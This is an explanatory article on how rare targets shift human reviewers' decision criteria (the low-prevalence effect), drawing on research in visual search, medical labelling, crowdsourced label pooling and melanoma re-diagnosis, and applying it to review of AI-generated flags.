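When people search luggage for weapons, rarity has the opposite effect. In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to find guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays, and cut the share of bags that contained one from 50% to 2%. The volunteers then missed far more of the weapons, mostly because their criterion had shifted and they were less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) cites this result as an example of the low-prevalence effect.

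Many later experiments had similar results. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, the task of finding a target among other objects. When targets became rare, people's criterion moved towards "no" by an average of 1.8 on a standardised scale where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Their d′ did not change consistently. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so some weaker results may have gone unpublished, but Caruso and colleagues doubt that these could overturn so large an average.

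The effect also appears in hospitals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the screening service had missed 30% of the same cancers, according to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a report on the trade site HealthManagement.org. The setting changed along with the prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

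The low-prevalence effect also applies to dangerous targets. Zsido, Hout and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, had students search crowded displays for snakes or for rabbits. Rarity increased misses about as much for snakes as for rabbits, and the snakes took longer to find. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found that, when people received feedback, rarity increased misses even for the most dangerous hazards in traffic videos, although people missed dangerous hazards less often than mild ones. Reviewers who look for threats of violence can't rely on the seriousness of the subject to prevent the effect.

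### The same dots, with and without feedback

The luggage volunteers searched cluttered pictures, whereas the students in the 2018 experiments judged one item at a time. That difference could not explain the opposite results, because older vigilance experiments had also produced the low-prevalence effect with single items. Feedback was a better candidate, because participants in many search experiments learned after each answer whether they were right, and the students in the 2018 experiments never did. Levari, who had led the 2018 work, joined Wolfe's group to test whether feedback mattered.

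For the 2021 study, the researchers analysed data from 51 people recruited online, who each judged two runs of 600 dots on the same purple-to-blue scale. In both runs, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the scale, and after that only 10% did, without any announcement. People got feedback in only one run, where a message after every answer showed whether it was correct, with the midpoint of the scale as the dividing line.

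Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue once blue dots became rare, as in the 2018 study. With feedback, the same people judged the same dots after the same fall in prevalence and called fewer of them blue across the whole range of colours, so the category narrowed instead of widening. Their d′ barely changed in either run. The researchers also tried other colours, textured patches and a different way of responding, but none of these reversed the effect of rarity as feedback did.

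Feedback also made people's boundaries more alike, because it taught them all the experimenters' midpoint. People without feedback decided for themselves where blue began, and their boundaries varied. A team of reviewers corrected by one source should likewise come to share a boundary, though in this experiment a shared boundary still moved when prevalence fell.

A moving boundary explains only part of what happened with feedback. When blue dots were rare, people sometimes answered "not blue" even to the bluest dots on the scale, which no plausible boundary would exclude. They also answered about 31 milliseconds faster than before. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may have made some of these errors because they traded accuracy for speed, in addition to shifting their criterion. A reviewer affected in both ways would dismiss more doubtful messages and also a few that any careful reader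 would confirm.

### Counting answers or counting errors

To explain the reversal, Lyu and colleagues propose that people try to behave consistently and check themselves with whatever information they have. Without feedback, they know only how often they have said yes. When they are also told "correct" or "incorrect", they learn what kinds of mistakes they make. A fall in prevalence changes both, and the two changes call for opposite corrections.

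The reviewers in the earlier example have a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0. Suppose the number of threats in their queue of 1,000 messages falls from 500 to 100.

| | 500 threats in the queue | 100 threats in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Messages confirmed | 500 | 227 |
| Threats missed | 79 | 16 |
| Harmless messages confirmed | 79 | 143 |

Reviewers without feedback notice that they say yes less than half as often as before. If they don't realise that threats have become rarer, they may conclude that they have grown too strict and become more lenient. To get back to 500 confirmations, they would have to lower their criterion to about −0.87, and they would then confirm 45% of the harmless messages.

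Reviewers with feedback notice that their mistakes, which used to divide evenly between misses and false alarms, now include nine false alarms for every miss, so they say yes less often. To make the two kinds of error equally common again, they would have to raise their criterion to about 0.72, and would then miss 39 of the 100 threats.

A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should raise the criterion even further, to about 1.10, where reviewers make 70 errors instead of 159. But 54 of those 70 are missed threats. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a sensible adjustment if all errors matter equally, but a dangerous one if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. A company that scores its reviewers on accuracy alone in a queue with few threats gives them a reason to miss more than half of the threats.

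The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the pattern of answers and did not measure what people were keeping track of. An earlier result counts against the part about answers. If people widen a category because they mistake a real fall in prevalence for their own strictness, warning them about the fall should stop them, but students in the 2018 experiments widened their category even after such a warning. Range-frequency theory, in which people judge each item by comparing it with the others, explains that result better. But if people relied on comparison alone, they would widen the category with or without feedback. Both processes may be at work, with feedback outweighing the effect of comparison.

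### Shapes, definitions and carry-over

The researchers repeated the experiment with 48 people, using a category that was new to the participants. The shapes ranged from bumpy ones, called Kikis, to rounded ones, called Boubas. Participants first read a description of each kind and saw examples. They then judged whether each shape was a Bouba, while the prevalence of Boubas fell from 50% to 10%.

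Feedback again made people more conservative. People whose first run had no feedback widened the category, even though they had read a definition and seen examples. A written definition therefore does not by itself prevent widening, a question that the 2018 study of research proposals had left open. The definition of a Bouba was short and covered a single visual property, so a detailed policy with many worked cases might do better.

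By contrast, the people who started with feedback did not widen their category when they moved on to the run without it. They seemed to keep the stricter boundary they had learned while Boubas were rare and apply it from the start of the next run.

Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, studied how long such a carry-over lasts. He used a phone app on which people compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. Over six days, 803 people made more than 300,000 judgments about whether a picture showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The pictures came in blocks of 80, of which either 50% or 20% were melanomas. People received feedback on either every answer or none.

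People were more conservative in the block after one with feedback and few melanomas, and more liberal after one with feedback and many. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. The carry-over was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it did not fade as the gap between blocks grew, even when Wolfe looked only at gaps of more than two hours. He compares the carry-over to education, because people seem to have learned something from the feedback and kept it.

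If the same holds at work, the mix of cases in a reviewer's training could matter long after the training ends. Trainers tend to use plenty of clear violations and correct every answer, which should leave new reviewers more inclined to say yes than their training material alone would suggest. But Wolfe only tested whether the effect carried over from one block of pictures to a very similar one. Nobody knows whether 80 corrected examples would still influence a reviewer after a month of uncorrected cases.

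### Professionals and blood cells

Volunteers who judge dots and moles have no professional standard to apply, so experts might be more consistent. In the 2025 blood-cell study, Lyu and colleagues compared 25 novices with 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. Everyone judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed a blast cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. Each person did one run with feedback and one without. In each run, half of the first 120 pictures showed blast cells, compared with 20% of the next 240.

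With feedback, both groups became more conservative when blast cells grew rare, though the professionals shifted less than the novices. The shift was significant both among professionals who examined more than 1,000 blood smears a year and among those who examined fewer than 500, so there was no sign that a heavier caseload protected against it. But each of these subgroups had nine people, so only a large difference between them would have shown up.

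Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly:

| Group | People | c at 50% blast cells | c at 20% blast cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who had feedback in their first run | 12 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Novices who had no feedback in their first run | 13 | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Professionals who had feedback in their first run | 12 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Professionals who had no feedback in their first run | 9 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

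Three of the four groups moved slightly towards "yes", the direction of widening. The groups were small and prevalence fell only to 20%, compared with 10% or 6% in the dot experiments, so a modest widening could have gone undetected. The skin-lesion study had far more data and a similar result. Without feedback, the average criterion was 0.34 when half the pictures were melanomas and 0.31 when a fifth were, a difference easily explained by chance. However, prevalence stayed constant within each of those blocks, whereas in the dot experiments it fell partway through the task.

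The novices in the table who began without feedback started near 0, while professionals who also began without feedback started at 0.37. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the professionals had brought a cautious habit from laboratories where blast cells are uncommon. Experienced reviewers may similarly apply a boundary from an old queue to a new one.

Feedback moved the boundary but did not change d′, so neither group got better at telling blast cells from other cells. A manager who introduces corrections to improve reviewers' judgment could change the confirmation rate without improving their skill, at least over a few hundred items.

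### Search without feedback

Results from visual search are more mixed. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, a conference abstract, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls, in blocks where 80% or 20% of the displays contained one. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts when Ts were rare and gave up sooner on displays without one. The 98 who received no feedback missed about as many at either prevalence, but reported more Ts that weren't there when real ones were rare.

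Cox interprets the additional false alarms as widening. That is reasonable, but if people had only adopted a more liberal criterion, misses should also have fallen, and they did not. People may have become more willing to accept a doubtful T and also a little less thorough in looking for one.

In the pooled search experiments, feedback increased the conservative shift by about 1.0 on the standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9). Removing feedback therefore weakens the low-prevalence effect in search tasks generally, but there is little evidence that it reliably widens the concept. One likely reason is that a searcher can miss a target by never looking at it, which cannot happen when a single dot fills the middle of the screen. Flag review includes both kinds of work. A moderator ruling on one short post only has to judge it, but one reading a year of messages to find a threat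 also has to search, and may miss the threat for reasons unrelated to where the boundary lies.

### What decides the direction

Feedback after every answer has the most consistent effect. It makes people more conservative when targets are rare, whether they are judging letters, colours, faces, fingerprints or cells. Without feedback, the outcome depends on whether people know how common the targets are and whether the category has a clear right answer.

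Knowing the prevalence can have the same effect as feedback. Lyu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with blood cells, in which Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues told people at the start of each block how common blast cells would be, but did not correct their answers. Both novices and experts became more conservative when the cells were rare. Similarly, radiologists who screen for breast cancer rarely find out straight away whether they were right, but they know that very few of the women they see have cancer.

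This is hard to reconcile with the failure of the 2018 warning, but the two experiments differed in at least two ways. Trueblood and colleagues gave people the actual rate, whereas the 2018 students heard only that blue dots would become less common, and could still have suspected that they were overdoing it. Also, specialists can usually determine whether a cell is a blast cell, but there is no correct boundary between purple and blue. Lyu and colleagues know of no study that has systematically compared categories with and without a clear standard, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

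People can also have the wrong prevalence in mind. In many large hospitals a machine screens blood samples first, so technologists know that they see a higher share of abnormal cells than patients have. Reviewers of AI flags face the same ambiguity about which prevalence to use. If threats make up 1% of a platform's messages and 29% of the review queue, a reviewer who thinks of the 1% will dismiss too many flags.

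Expectations can shift without any corrections. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) took a search where targets were rare and added displays that always contained one. In their last experiment, this raised the share of real targets that people found from 69% to 74%. The improvement did not depend significantly on whether people received feedback on the added displays, so the researchers attribute it mainly to a change in how common targets seemed to be. The benefit was largely confined to targets that resembled the added ones. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Gold-standard items in a review queue could have the same effect, even if the company adds them only to measure performance.

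The clarity of the category matters mostly when people have neither feedback nor a known rate. Under those conditions, widening is reliable for colours and has also appeared with sounds, but it is much less reliable when the question has a factually correct answer. Three studies asked people, without feedback, whether two photographs showed the same person. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary, one found a shift towards "yes", one a small shift and one no change. Fingerprint examiners became more conservative with feedback and showed no shift without it. People who are confident of their answers may be able to work out that targets have become rare. Cox's results with letters don't fit this pattern neatly, because false alarms rose even though a T is easy to tell from an L.

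### Fraud, policy violations and appeals

These experiments did not include fraud analysts or content moderators, so any prediction about them must be based on how their work resembles the laboratory tasks. The main kinds of review differ on all three conditions.

| Kind of review | Does the reviewer learn the outcome? | Does the reviewer know how common targets are? | Is there a clear right answer? |
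|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Often, but weeks later | Roughly, from past losses | Usually |
| Policy categories such as threats | Rarely | Only from other reviewers' verdicts | Not for borderline cases |
| Queues with appeals | Only when a user contests a confirmed flag | Appeals add little | Whatever the appeal reviewer decides |

A fraud analyst who clears a stolen card will often hear about it when the cardholder disputes the charge. Whether a charge was fraudulent is usually a matter of fact, although this is less clear in scams where victims authorise the payment themselves. With a clear standard and real outcomes, fraud review seems to be the setting where a category is least likely to widen unnoticed, but the feedback comes late, and Lyu and colleagues point out that delayed or incomplete feedback still needs testing. Caruso and colleagues cite research in which delay disrupted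 the learning that people do without noticing but left deliberate learning intact. If the low-prevalence effect depends on learning without noticing, late news of a fraud may do little to change what an analyst counts as fraud from day to day.

The feedback in fraud work can also be lopsided. A payment that an analyst wrongly clears shows up as a loss, but one wrongly blocked may come to light only if the customer complains. In experiments where researchers falsely told searchers that they had missed targets, the searchers found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer, even though it was rare. An analyst who hears mostly about missed fraud may therefore widen the category of fraud, despite receiving feedback.

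Policy categories come closest to the conditions of the 2018 study. No later event settles a borderline case, and the platform counts threats using the same sort of verdicts that might be drifting. If prevalence in the queue falls and nobody corrects individual decisions, reviewers' categories are more likely to widen than narrow. A periodic accuracy score may not help much. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given only as a summary after a block of trials, although all six of their estimates came from Zsido and colleagues. If specialists correct each decision, reviewers will learn the specialists' boundary, and low prevalence will push them towards missing more violations.

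Appeals give reviewers feedback on false alarms but usually not on misses. A user whose post is removed has a reason to contest the decision, but when a moderator dismisses a real threat, nobody appeals unless the platform lets the person who reported it object. If one in ten of the 143 wrongly sanctioned users in the earlier example appeals and wins, the reviewers learn of 14 false alarms and none of their 16 misses. Wolfe describes a similar imbalance at airports, where screeners who open a suspicious bag find out immediately if they were wrong, but get no feedback when they overlook a weapon.

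Reviewers should become more conservative when they don't hear about their misses. In a memory experiment that Wolfe cites, researchers falsely told people that their misses were correct answers, and those people became less willing to say yes. Reviewers may learn much the same thing when a missed threat never draws a complaint. Direct evidence on partial feedback is weaker. In Song and Wolfe's study of road hazards, people who received only partial feedback showed no significant low-prevalence effect, although their results leaned in that direction.

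An appeal can influence a reviewer only if the reviewer hears the result. If a separate team decides appeals and gives the original reviewers no feedback, their category can widen as freely as if nobody could appeal. Any results the reviewers do receive reflect the appeal team's own boundary, which may also be drifting.

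## A field experiment with paid labellers of medical images

An organisation that cannot check every verdict can still correct its reviewers on gold-standard items, whose answers it already knows. It then has to choose how many of those items will be true targets. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment in 2026 to test whether that choice affects people's verdicts on everything else. They had 290 people label blood cells on DiagnosUs, the phone app that Wolfe used to study skin lesions. In every group, cancerous blast cells made up 20% of the unlabelled stream. They made up either 20% or 50% of the gold-standard items.

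### Contests for small prizes

The app DiagnosUs presents labelling as a contest. According to MIT News' *Gamifying medical data labeling to advance AI*, about half of its users are medical students and most of the rest are doctors, nurses and other medical professionals. Medical AI companies use their answers to train algorithms.

Erik Duhaime, one of the experiment's authors, is co-founder and chief executive of the company behind the app (Centaur Labs, *Our mission is to accelerate AI breakthroughs in science and healthcare*). The company sells labels, so it benefits from evidence that it can make them reliable. This is a reason to be more cautious about the study's remedies than about the problem it found, since a supplier gains little from reporting that ordinary yes/no labels missed more than a quarter of the cancerous cells.

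The researchers randomly assigned the app's users to four groups. Two groups answered yes or no to whether each picture showed a blast cell, and two gave a probability with a slider. For each kind of answer, blast cells made up 20% of the gold-standard items in one group and 50% in the other. A third of the pictures in every contest were gold-standard items, and users learned the right answer after each one. The other pictures came from the unlabelled stream. Users got no feedback on these, but the researchers knew the answers and could count the errors.

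People had to label at least 200 pictures to qualify for a prize, and only gold-standard items counted towards the ranking. Twelve people in each contest won between $1 and $30. Someone who labelled 200 pictures would see about 67 gold-standard items, including about 13 blast cells in one version and 33 in the other. The remaining 133 pictures would include about 27 blast cells in either version.

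### How the gold-standard items moved the boundary

With 20% blast cells in the feedback, people missed about 35–40% of the blast cells in the unlabelled stream and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. The midpoints of these ranges give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4, which is a clear bias towards answering "no". With 50% blast cells in the feedback, people missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer together. Both groups judged the same stream, so the mix of gold-standard items had moved the boundary.

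The experiment does not show how much of this came from the corrections, because balanced gold-standard items also raised the share of blast cells among all the pictures people saw, from 20% to 30%. In the search experiments by Becker and colleagues, adding extra targets reduced misses whether or not people received feedback on them, so seeing more blast cells may have been enough.

The contests also scored yes/no answers on accuracy alone, which rewards players for saying yes less often when targets are rare. For a player with a d′ of 1.5, the best c is about 0.94 if 20% of the gold-standard items show blast cells, and the player misses 58% of those items. If half do, the best c is 0 and the player misses 23%. Players under 20% feedback had moved less than halfway to the strategy that would have won them the most money. A company could counter this without changing the mixture by penalising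 misses more heavily in its scoring.

Older field evidence comes from a very different task. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge whether products matched a shopper's search. About 83% of the results did not match. The researchers varied the share of non-matching results among the training questions from 8% to 84%. Workers saw an explanation whenever they got a training question wrong. Of the 255 people who came to the task, 116 passed the initial training.

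Individual workers were most accurate, at 79%, when the training questions had nearly the same mixture as the real task. Even so, they would have scored better by answering "not matching" every time. The majority vote was most accurate when matching and non-matching results were about equally common in training, at 87.7% compared with 85% for the realistic mixture. Choosing the mixture by individual accuracy alone would therefore have made the pooled labels less accurate. However, each mixture was tested on only one small group of workers, and the share of off-topic results also varied, so the exact ranking of the mixtures is uncertain.

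Balanced feedback might not have to continue throughout the work. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a short period of practice at the start, with many targets and full feedback, seemed to help people who then searched for rare targets without feedback. Most other interventions in that line of research, which mainly used baggage X-rays, did not work.

In Wolfe's skin-lesion study, however, people who received feedback on an even mixture were more willing to say "melanoma" than people who saw the same mixture without feedback. Wolfe reasons that there must be some prevalence at which feedback would not move the boundary, but he did not have the data to find it. A company that chooses 50% because it sounds fair may therefore be widening the category.

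### Why pooling left so many misses

Labelling companies usually collect several opinions on each item, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. The classic argument for this is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem that a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem assumes competence and independence. In the simplest version, each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong, and one voter's mistake must not make another's more likely.

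Rare targets can undermine the first assumption. Under the earlier formula for three independent voters, p³ + 3p²(1 − p), a majority does better than one person when p, each person's chance of recognising a blast cell, is above 0.5, but worse when p is below 0.5. Epping and colleagues found such a case when they reanalysed data from Trueblood's blood-cell experiment, *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021). At 10% prevalence, individuals missed 51.1% of blast cells, so p was 0.489. On the same reasoning, a majority of three would miss 51.7%, and a majority of 101 would miss about 59%. In the real data, too, the pooled miss rate rose as more people were added. The loss can be much larger when p is lower. If each person missed 70%, a majority of three would miss 78%.

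On DiagnosUs, individuals recognised more than half of the blast cells even under 20% feedback, so pooling their answers should have reduced the share missed. For each cell, the researchers drew nine answers at random and took the share that were "blast". The pooled yes/no labels missed 28% of blast cells, compared with 35–40% for individuals. But if every cell had been equally hard and people's errors had been independent, the pooled labels would have missed only 17–27%.

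The likely reason is that people tended to miss the same cells. Suppose that three quarters of the blast cells are easier to recognise, and that 75% of people recognise each easier cell but only 25% recognise each harder one. An individual then misses 37.5% of the blast cells on average, and a majority of nine misses 27%. Thousands of votes per cell would only lower the miss rate to 25%, because the majority would still be wrong about every hard cell.

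Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption often fails because jurors respond to the same evidence. The assumption requires the truth itself to be the latest common cause of all the votes. Labellers who look at the same blurred photograph similarly share evidence. On DiagnosUs, members of a group also shared a feedback mixture, which pushed them all in the same direction.

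Majority voting enlarges a shift that all labellers share, as with the borderline message in the earlier example. If feedback with few blast cells lowers the share of people who recognise a doubtful blast cell from 55% to 40%, the chance that a majority of nine labellers gets it right falls from 62% to 27%.

Pooling was much better at removing false alarms. Individuals had wrongly flagged 10–15% of the non-blast cells, but the pooled yes/no labels wrongly flagged no more than about 3%. Of the 750 pictures in the unlabelled set, 150 showed blast cells, so the pooled labels missed about 42 of those and wrongly added at most 18 others. Estimating prevalence from these labels would give less than 17% instead of 20%. The extra votes had made the labels more accurate overall but left the category too narrow.

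### From the labels to the networks

Epping and colleagues then trained convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier, on the pooled labels. They took a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on about four fifths of the cell pictures. They tested it on the remaining fifth against the true answers, and repeated this with 100 different splits.

Networks trained on the yes/no labels from the 20% group missed 24% of blast cells (about 36 of the 150), while the labels themselves missed 28% (about 42). A network can correct an occasional labelling error if the cell resembles others that people labelled correctly. It is less likely to correct errors that affect a whole kind of cell, because it then learns from the training data that such cells are harmless.

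The difference between the feedback groups carried over to the networks trained on their labels. Those trained on the 20% groups' labels missed significantly more blast cells, and raised slightly fewer false alarms, than those trained on the 50% groups' labels. None of the networks was trained on gold-standard items, so the mixture of those items could affect them only through people's labels for other images.

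### Correcting the probabilities

A yes/no answer doesn't show how sure the person was. *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a skin lesion that three people judge to be a harmless mole with probabilities of 55%, 60% and 5%. A vote labels it a mole by two to one, but the average probability is 40%, so averaging labels it a melanoma because the one confident person counts for more. The study compared 200 people who gave yes/no answers about blood cells with 200 who gave probabilities. Individuals in both groups were right 66.3% of the time. Pooling raised accuracy to 82.9% for yes/no answers and 88.2% for probabilities.

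Probabilities helped on DiagnosUs too. Under 20% feedback, individuals missed about as many blast cells with the slider as with yes/no answers, counting any probability above 50% as a yes, but their pooled probabilities missed far fewer. The researchers then tried to correct the probabilities with a formula that is linear in log-odds:

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the probability someone gave and f(p) is the corrected one. The odds, p/(1 − p), are 4 for a probability of 80% and 1 for 50%. The parameter α stretches or compresses the log-odds, and β shifts them all towards "yes" or "no". The researchers estimated both parameters from the gold-standard items, whose answers were known.

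They first corrected each person separately. Under 20% feedback this made misses much more common:

| Answers under 20% feedback | Blast cells missed by individuals | Blast cells missed by pooled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Probabilities, uncorrected | 35–40% | Well below 28% |
| Probabilities, corrected for each person | 58% | About 55% |
| Probabilities, corrected for each person and again after pooling | 58% | About 9% |

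Epping and colleagues suggest that correcting individuals is unstable, because each person sees few gold-standard items, and that it can overcorrect when targets are rare. With perhaps 13 blast cells to learn from, the estimates must be noisy. But misses would probably have risen even with perfect estimates. The correction aims to calibrate each probability, so that about 30% of the cells rated 30% are blast cells. When only a fifth of cells are blast cells and the judge is moderately skilled, a calibrated probability seldom exceeds 50%, even for a blast cell.

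The earlier calculation about prizes gives the same result. Saying "yes" only when an honest probability exceeds 50% produces the fewest errors. For someone with a d′ of 1.5 and 20% blast cells, this strategy produces 58% misses and 5% false alarms, compared with 58% misses and about 3% false alarms in the corrected answers. Under 50% feedback, where the same strategy doesn't favour "no", correcting individuals changed the error rates very little.

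Averaging these honest probabilities can also understate the combined evidence. Suppose three people each give a cell a 40% chance of being a blast cell, when the starting chance is 20%. Each has found enough evidence to raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.67. If their evidence is independent, combining it raises the odds to about 4.7, a probability of 83%. The average of the three answers is still 40%, so the pooled label is "no".

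The pooled labels showed this pattern. In one example dataset, about 75% of the cells with a pooled average between 29% and 43% were blast cells, but all the cells in that range were labelled "no". The researchers then fitted a second correction to the pooled averages for gold-standard items, which moved many of these cells above 50%. Misses fell to about 9%, while false alarms rose only to about 3%. Adding more people now also helped, whereas without the second correction the miss rate had stayed near 55% however many people they pooled.

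The formula needs β here to correct averages that fall on the wrong side of 50%. Peker and Wilkening (2022) warn in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* that this can happen when people share a starting belief far from 50%, and that making such an average more extreme increases the error. With α = 3 and β = 0, for example, an average of 36% becomes 15%. With α = 3 and β = 2.8, it becomes 75%, while an average of 10% falls to about 2%. Peker and Wilkening estimate the shared starting belief by also asking people what they think others will answer. DiagnosUs doesn't need that question, because the gold-standard items show how far the averages are off.

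In the 20% groups, networks trained on labels with both corrections missed the fewest blast cells. Their probabilities were also the most reliable, though every network was less well calibrated than its training labels. A companion paper, *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, likewise found that training on corrected probabilities made networks more accurate and brought them closer to expert judgments.

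The two remedies can conflict. A correction fitted to balanced gold-standard items is calibrated for a stream in which half the cells are blast cells. If only a fifth are, a cell that it gives a 50% chance of being a blast cell actually has a 20% chance. Epping and colleagues recommend using one set of gold-standard items that matches the real prevalence to measure performance, and another, possibly balanced, for feedback. Fitting the correction to the first set would avoid the mismatch.

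### From blood cells to flags

The experiment is evidence that where people draw a boundary can depend on a setting unrelated to the written rule, and that a classifier trained on their verdicts can inherit much of the resulting shift. This evidence is more relevant to paid reviewers of flagging systems than a laboratory session with students would be, because it comes from a commercial platform where people compete for money.

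The direction of the shift is less certain to carry over to moderators. Realistic feedback made labellers on DiagnosUs miss cases, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. But everyone received feedback on a third of the pictures, so the study did not test whether a category widens when reviewers get no feedback. Moderators who rarely see a gold-standard item could shift the other way.

The researchers also did not follow anyone over months. They compared groups that each had a fixed gold-standard mixture from the first practice picture, so they measured a difference between the groups' boundaries, not a gradual change in any one boundary. Their networks learned from one set of labels and did not affect which pictures people saw next. Wolfe found that the effect of feedback persisted into later contests, which suggests that such a shift could last for days, but reviewers' careers are much longer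 than that.

A changing mixture could still turn the effect into drift. Suppose a company starts with a balanced set of gold-standard messages and keeps adding recent ones from its queue, where threats are rare. The feedback would gradually contain fewer threats, and reviewers would probably become more reluctant to call a message a threat, although the policy had not changed. If the company instead added mostly confirmed violations, because those are the cases it worries about, reviewers would probably become more willing to call a message a threat.

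The remedies may not transfer to flag review as easily as the problem does. Players on DiagnosUs choose to enter contests, and 518 of the 803 people in Wolfe's study said they took part to improve their skills. Employees with quotas may respond differently to feedback. The correction after pooling also applies to an average of several probabilities for each item, so a platform that sends each flag to one reviewer can't use it.

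For policy categories such as threats, fitting α and β moves the labels towards the boundary of the specialists who supplied the gold-standard answers. If the specialists have drifted, the correction will add their drift to the training data, even if the reviewers' boundary has not moved.

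## Pathologists re-reading old skin biopsies

The experiments described so far tracked people's boundaries over days at most. Pathology archives allow a much longer comparison because laboratories often keep the glass slides they used to diagnose biopsies. Researchers can hide the old diagnoses and ask today's specialists to judge the same slides. The slides then work like anchor items, although nobody kept them for that purpose.

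Melanoma is an obvious candidate for this design because recorded cases have risen steeply in many countries while deaths have stayed fairly stable. An English study, *Melanoma epidemic*, concluded that the rise was probably due to pathologists classifying harmless lesions as early melanoma, and suggested comparing old and new slides directly to confirm it.

### Forty slides from Boston

*Increased diagnosis of thin superficial spreading melanomas* (Frangos, Duncan and colleagues, 2012) reports a re-reading of 40 slides from Massachusetts General Hospital, dating from 1988 to 1990. The original pathologists had diagnosed 11 as melanoma, all thin and still spreading sideways through the upper skin, and the other 29 as dysplastic nevi with severe atypia, which are moles whose cells look very abnormal but are not cancerous. In 2008 and 2009, nine dermatopathologists (pathologists who specialise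 in skin) judged all 40 slides without knowing the earlier diagnoses.

On average, the nine pathologists diagnosed 18 melanomas, compared with 11 originally. A majority agreed with the original diagnosis for each of the 11 melanomas, and a majority also called four of the 29 nevi melanoma. According to *Not Your Mother's Melanoma*, a review of early diagnosis, some of the pathologists changed their own original diagnoses from benign to melanoma.

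Elder (2024), in *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, treats the result as evidence that the definition of melanoma has expanded. Because the slides were the same, more sun exposure or more frequent skin checks could not have raised the count, but the makeup of the set could have.

### Why random reversals would raise the count

The set contained many more nevi than melanomas. If readers reversed 20% of the diagnoses in each group at random, they would drop 2.2 of the 11 melanomas and add 5.8 of the 29 nevi. The count would rise to 14.6, although nobody's boundary had moved. For any reversal rate r that applies equally to both groups, the new count is

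11(1 − r) + 29r = 11 + 18r

which reaches 18 when r is 39%. The average reader would then have dropped about four of the original melanomas. If the nine readers' reversals were independent, the chance that all 11 melanomas would keep a majority would be only about 5%. Equal random flipping is therefore a poor explanation for the whole rise.

Majority diagnoses can stay the same despite many individual reversals, though. If each reader had a 24% chance of reversing their diagnosis of each melanoma, all 11 melanomas would still keep their majority diagnosis about 60% of the time. The agreement scores are more informative, and they suggest that individual readers seldom reversed their melanoma diagnoses. Kappa was 0.88 for the original melanomas and 0.47 for the nevi.

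Even so, the stability of the melanomas does not prove that the boundary moved, because the two groups may not have been equally difficult. The 29 nevi all had severe atypia, the grade closest to melanoma. The 11 melanomas were thin, but they may have been clearer cases. In that case readers would have kept most of the melanoma diagnoses and reversed many of the nevus diagnoses in any year, including 1990.

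The researchers also compared nine new opinions with one recorded diagnosis per slide. Perhaps most pathologists in 1989 would also have called the four upgraded nevi melanoma. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed several independent readings from the time.

They acknowledged the unbalanced set as a limitation, along with the lack of clinical information, the single slide per case and the forced choice between two answers.

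### How often pathologists contradict themselves

A fair test of drift must account for how much diagnoses change when almost no time has passed. The largest source of data on this is *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), in which 187 pathologists from ten US states gave 8,976 readings of 240 skin biopsies. Each case received ten different diagnostic terms on average, and the researchers sorted these terms into five classes of increasing seriousness. Class III includes both severely atypical nevi and melanoma in situ, which is confined to the top layer of skin. Class IV covers thin invasive melanomas, and class V covers thicker ones.

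At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same glass slides again without being told they had seen the cases before. They gave the same class 67% of the time. Of 1,091 readings that had been class III, 227 (21%) moved up to class IV or V. Of 840 that had been class IV, 204 (24%) moved down. The total number of invasive melanoma diagnoses rose only from 1,871 to 1,929 because most of the reversals cancelled out.

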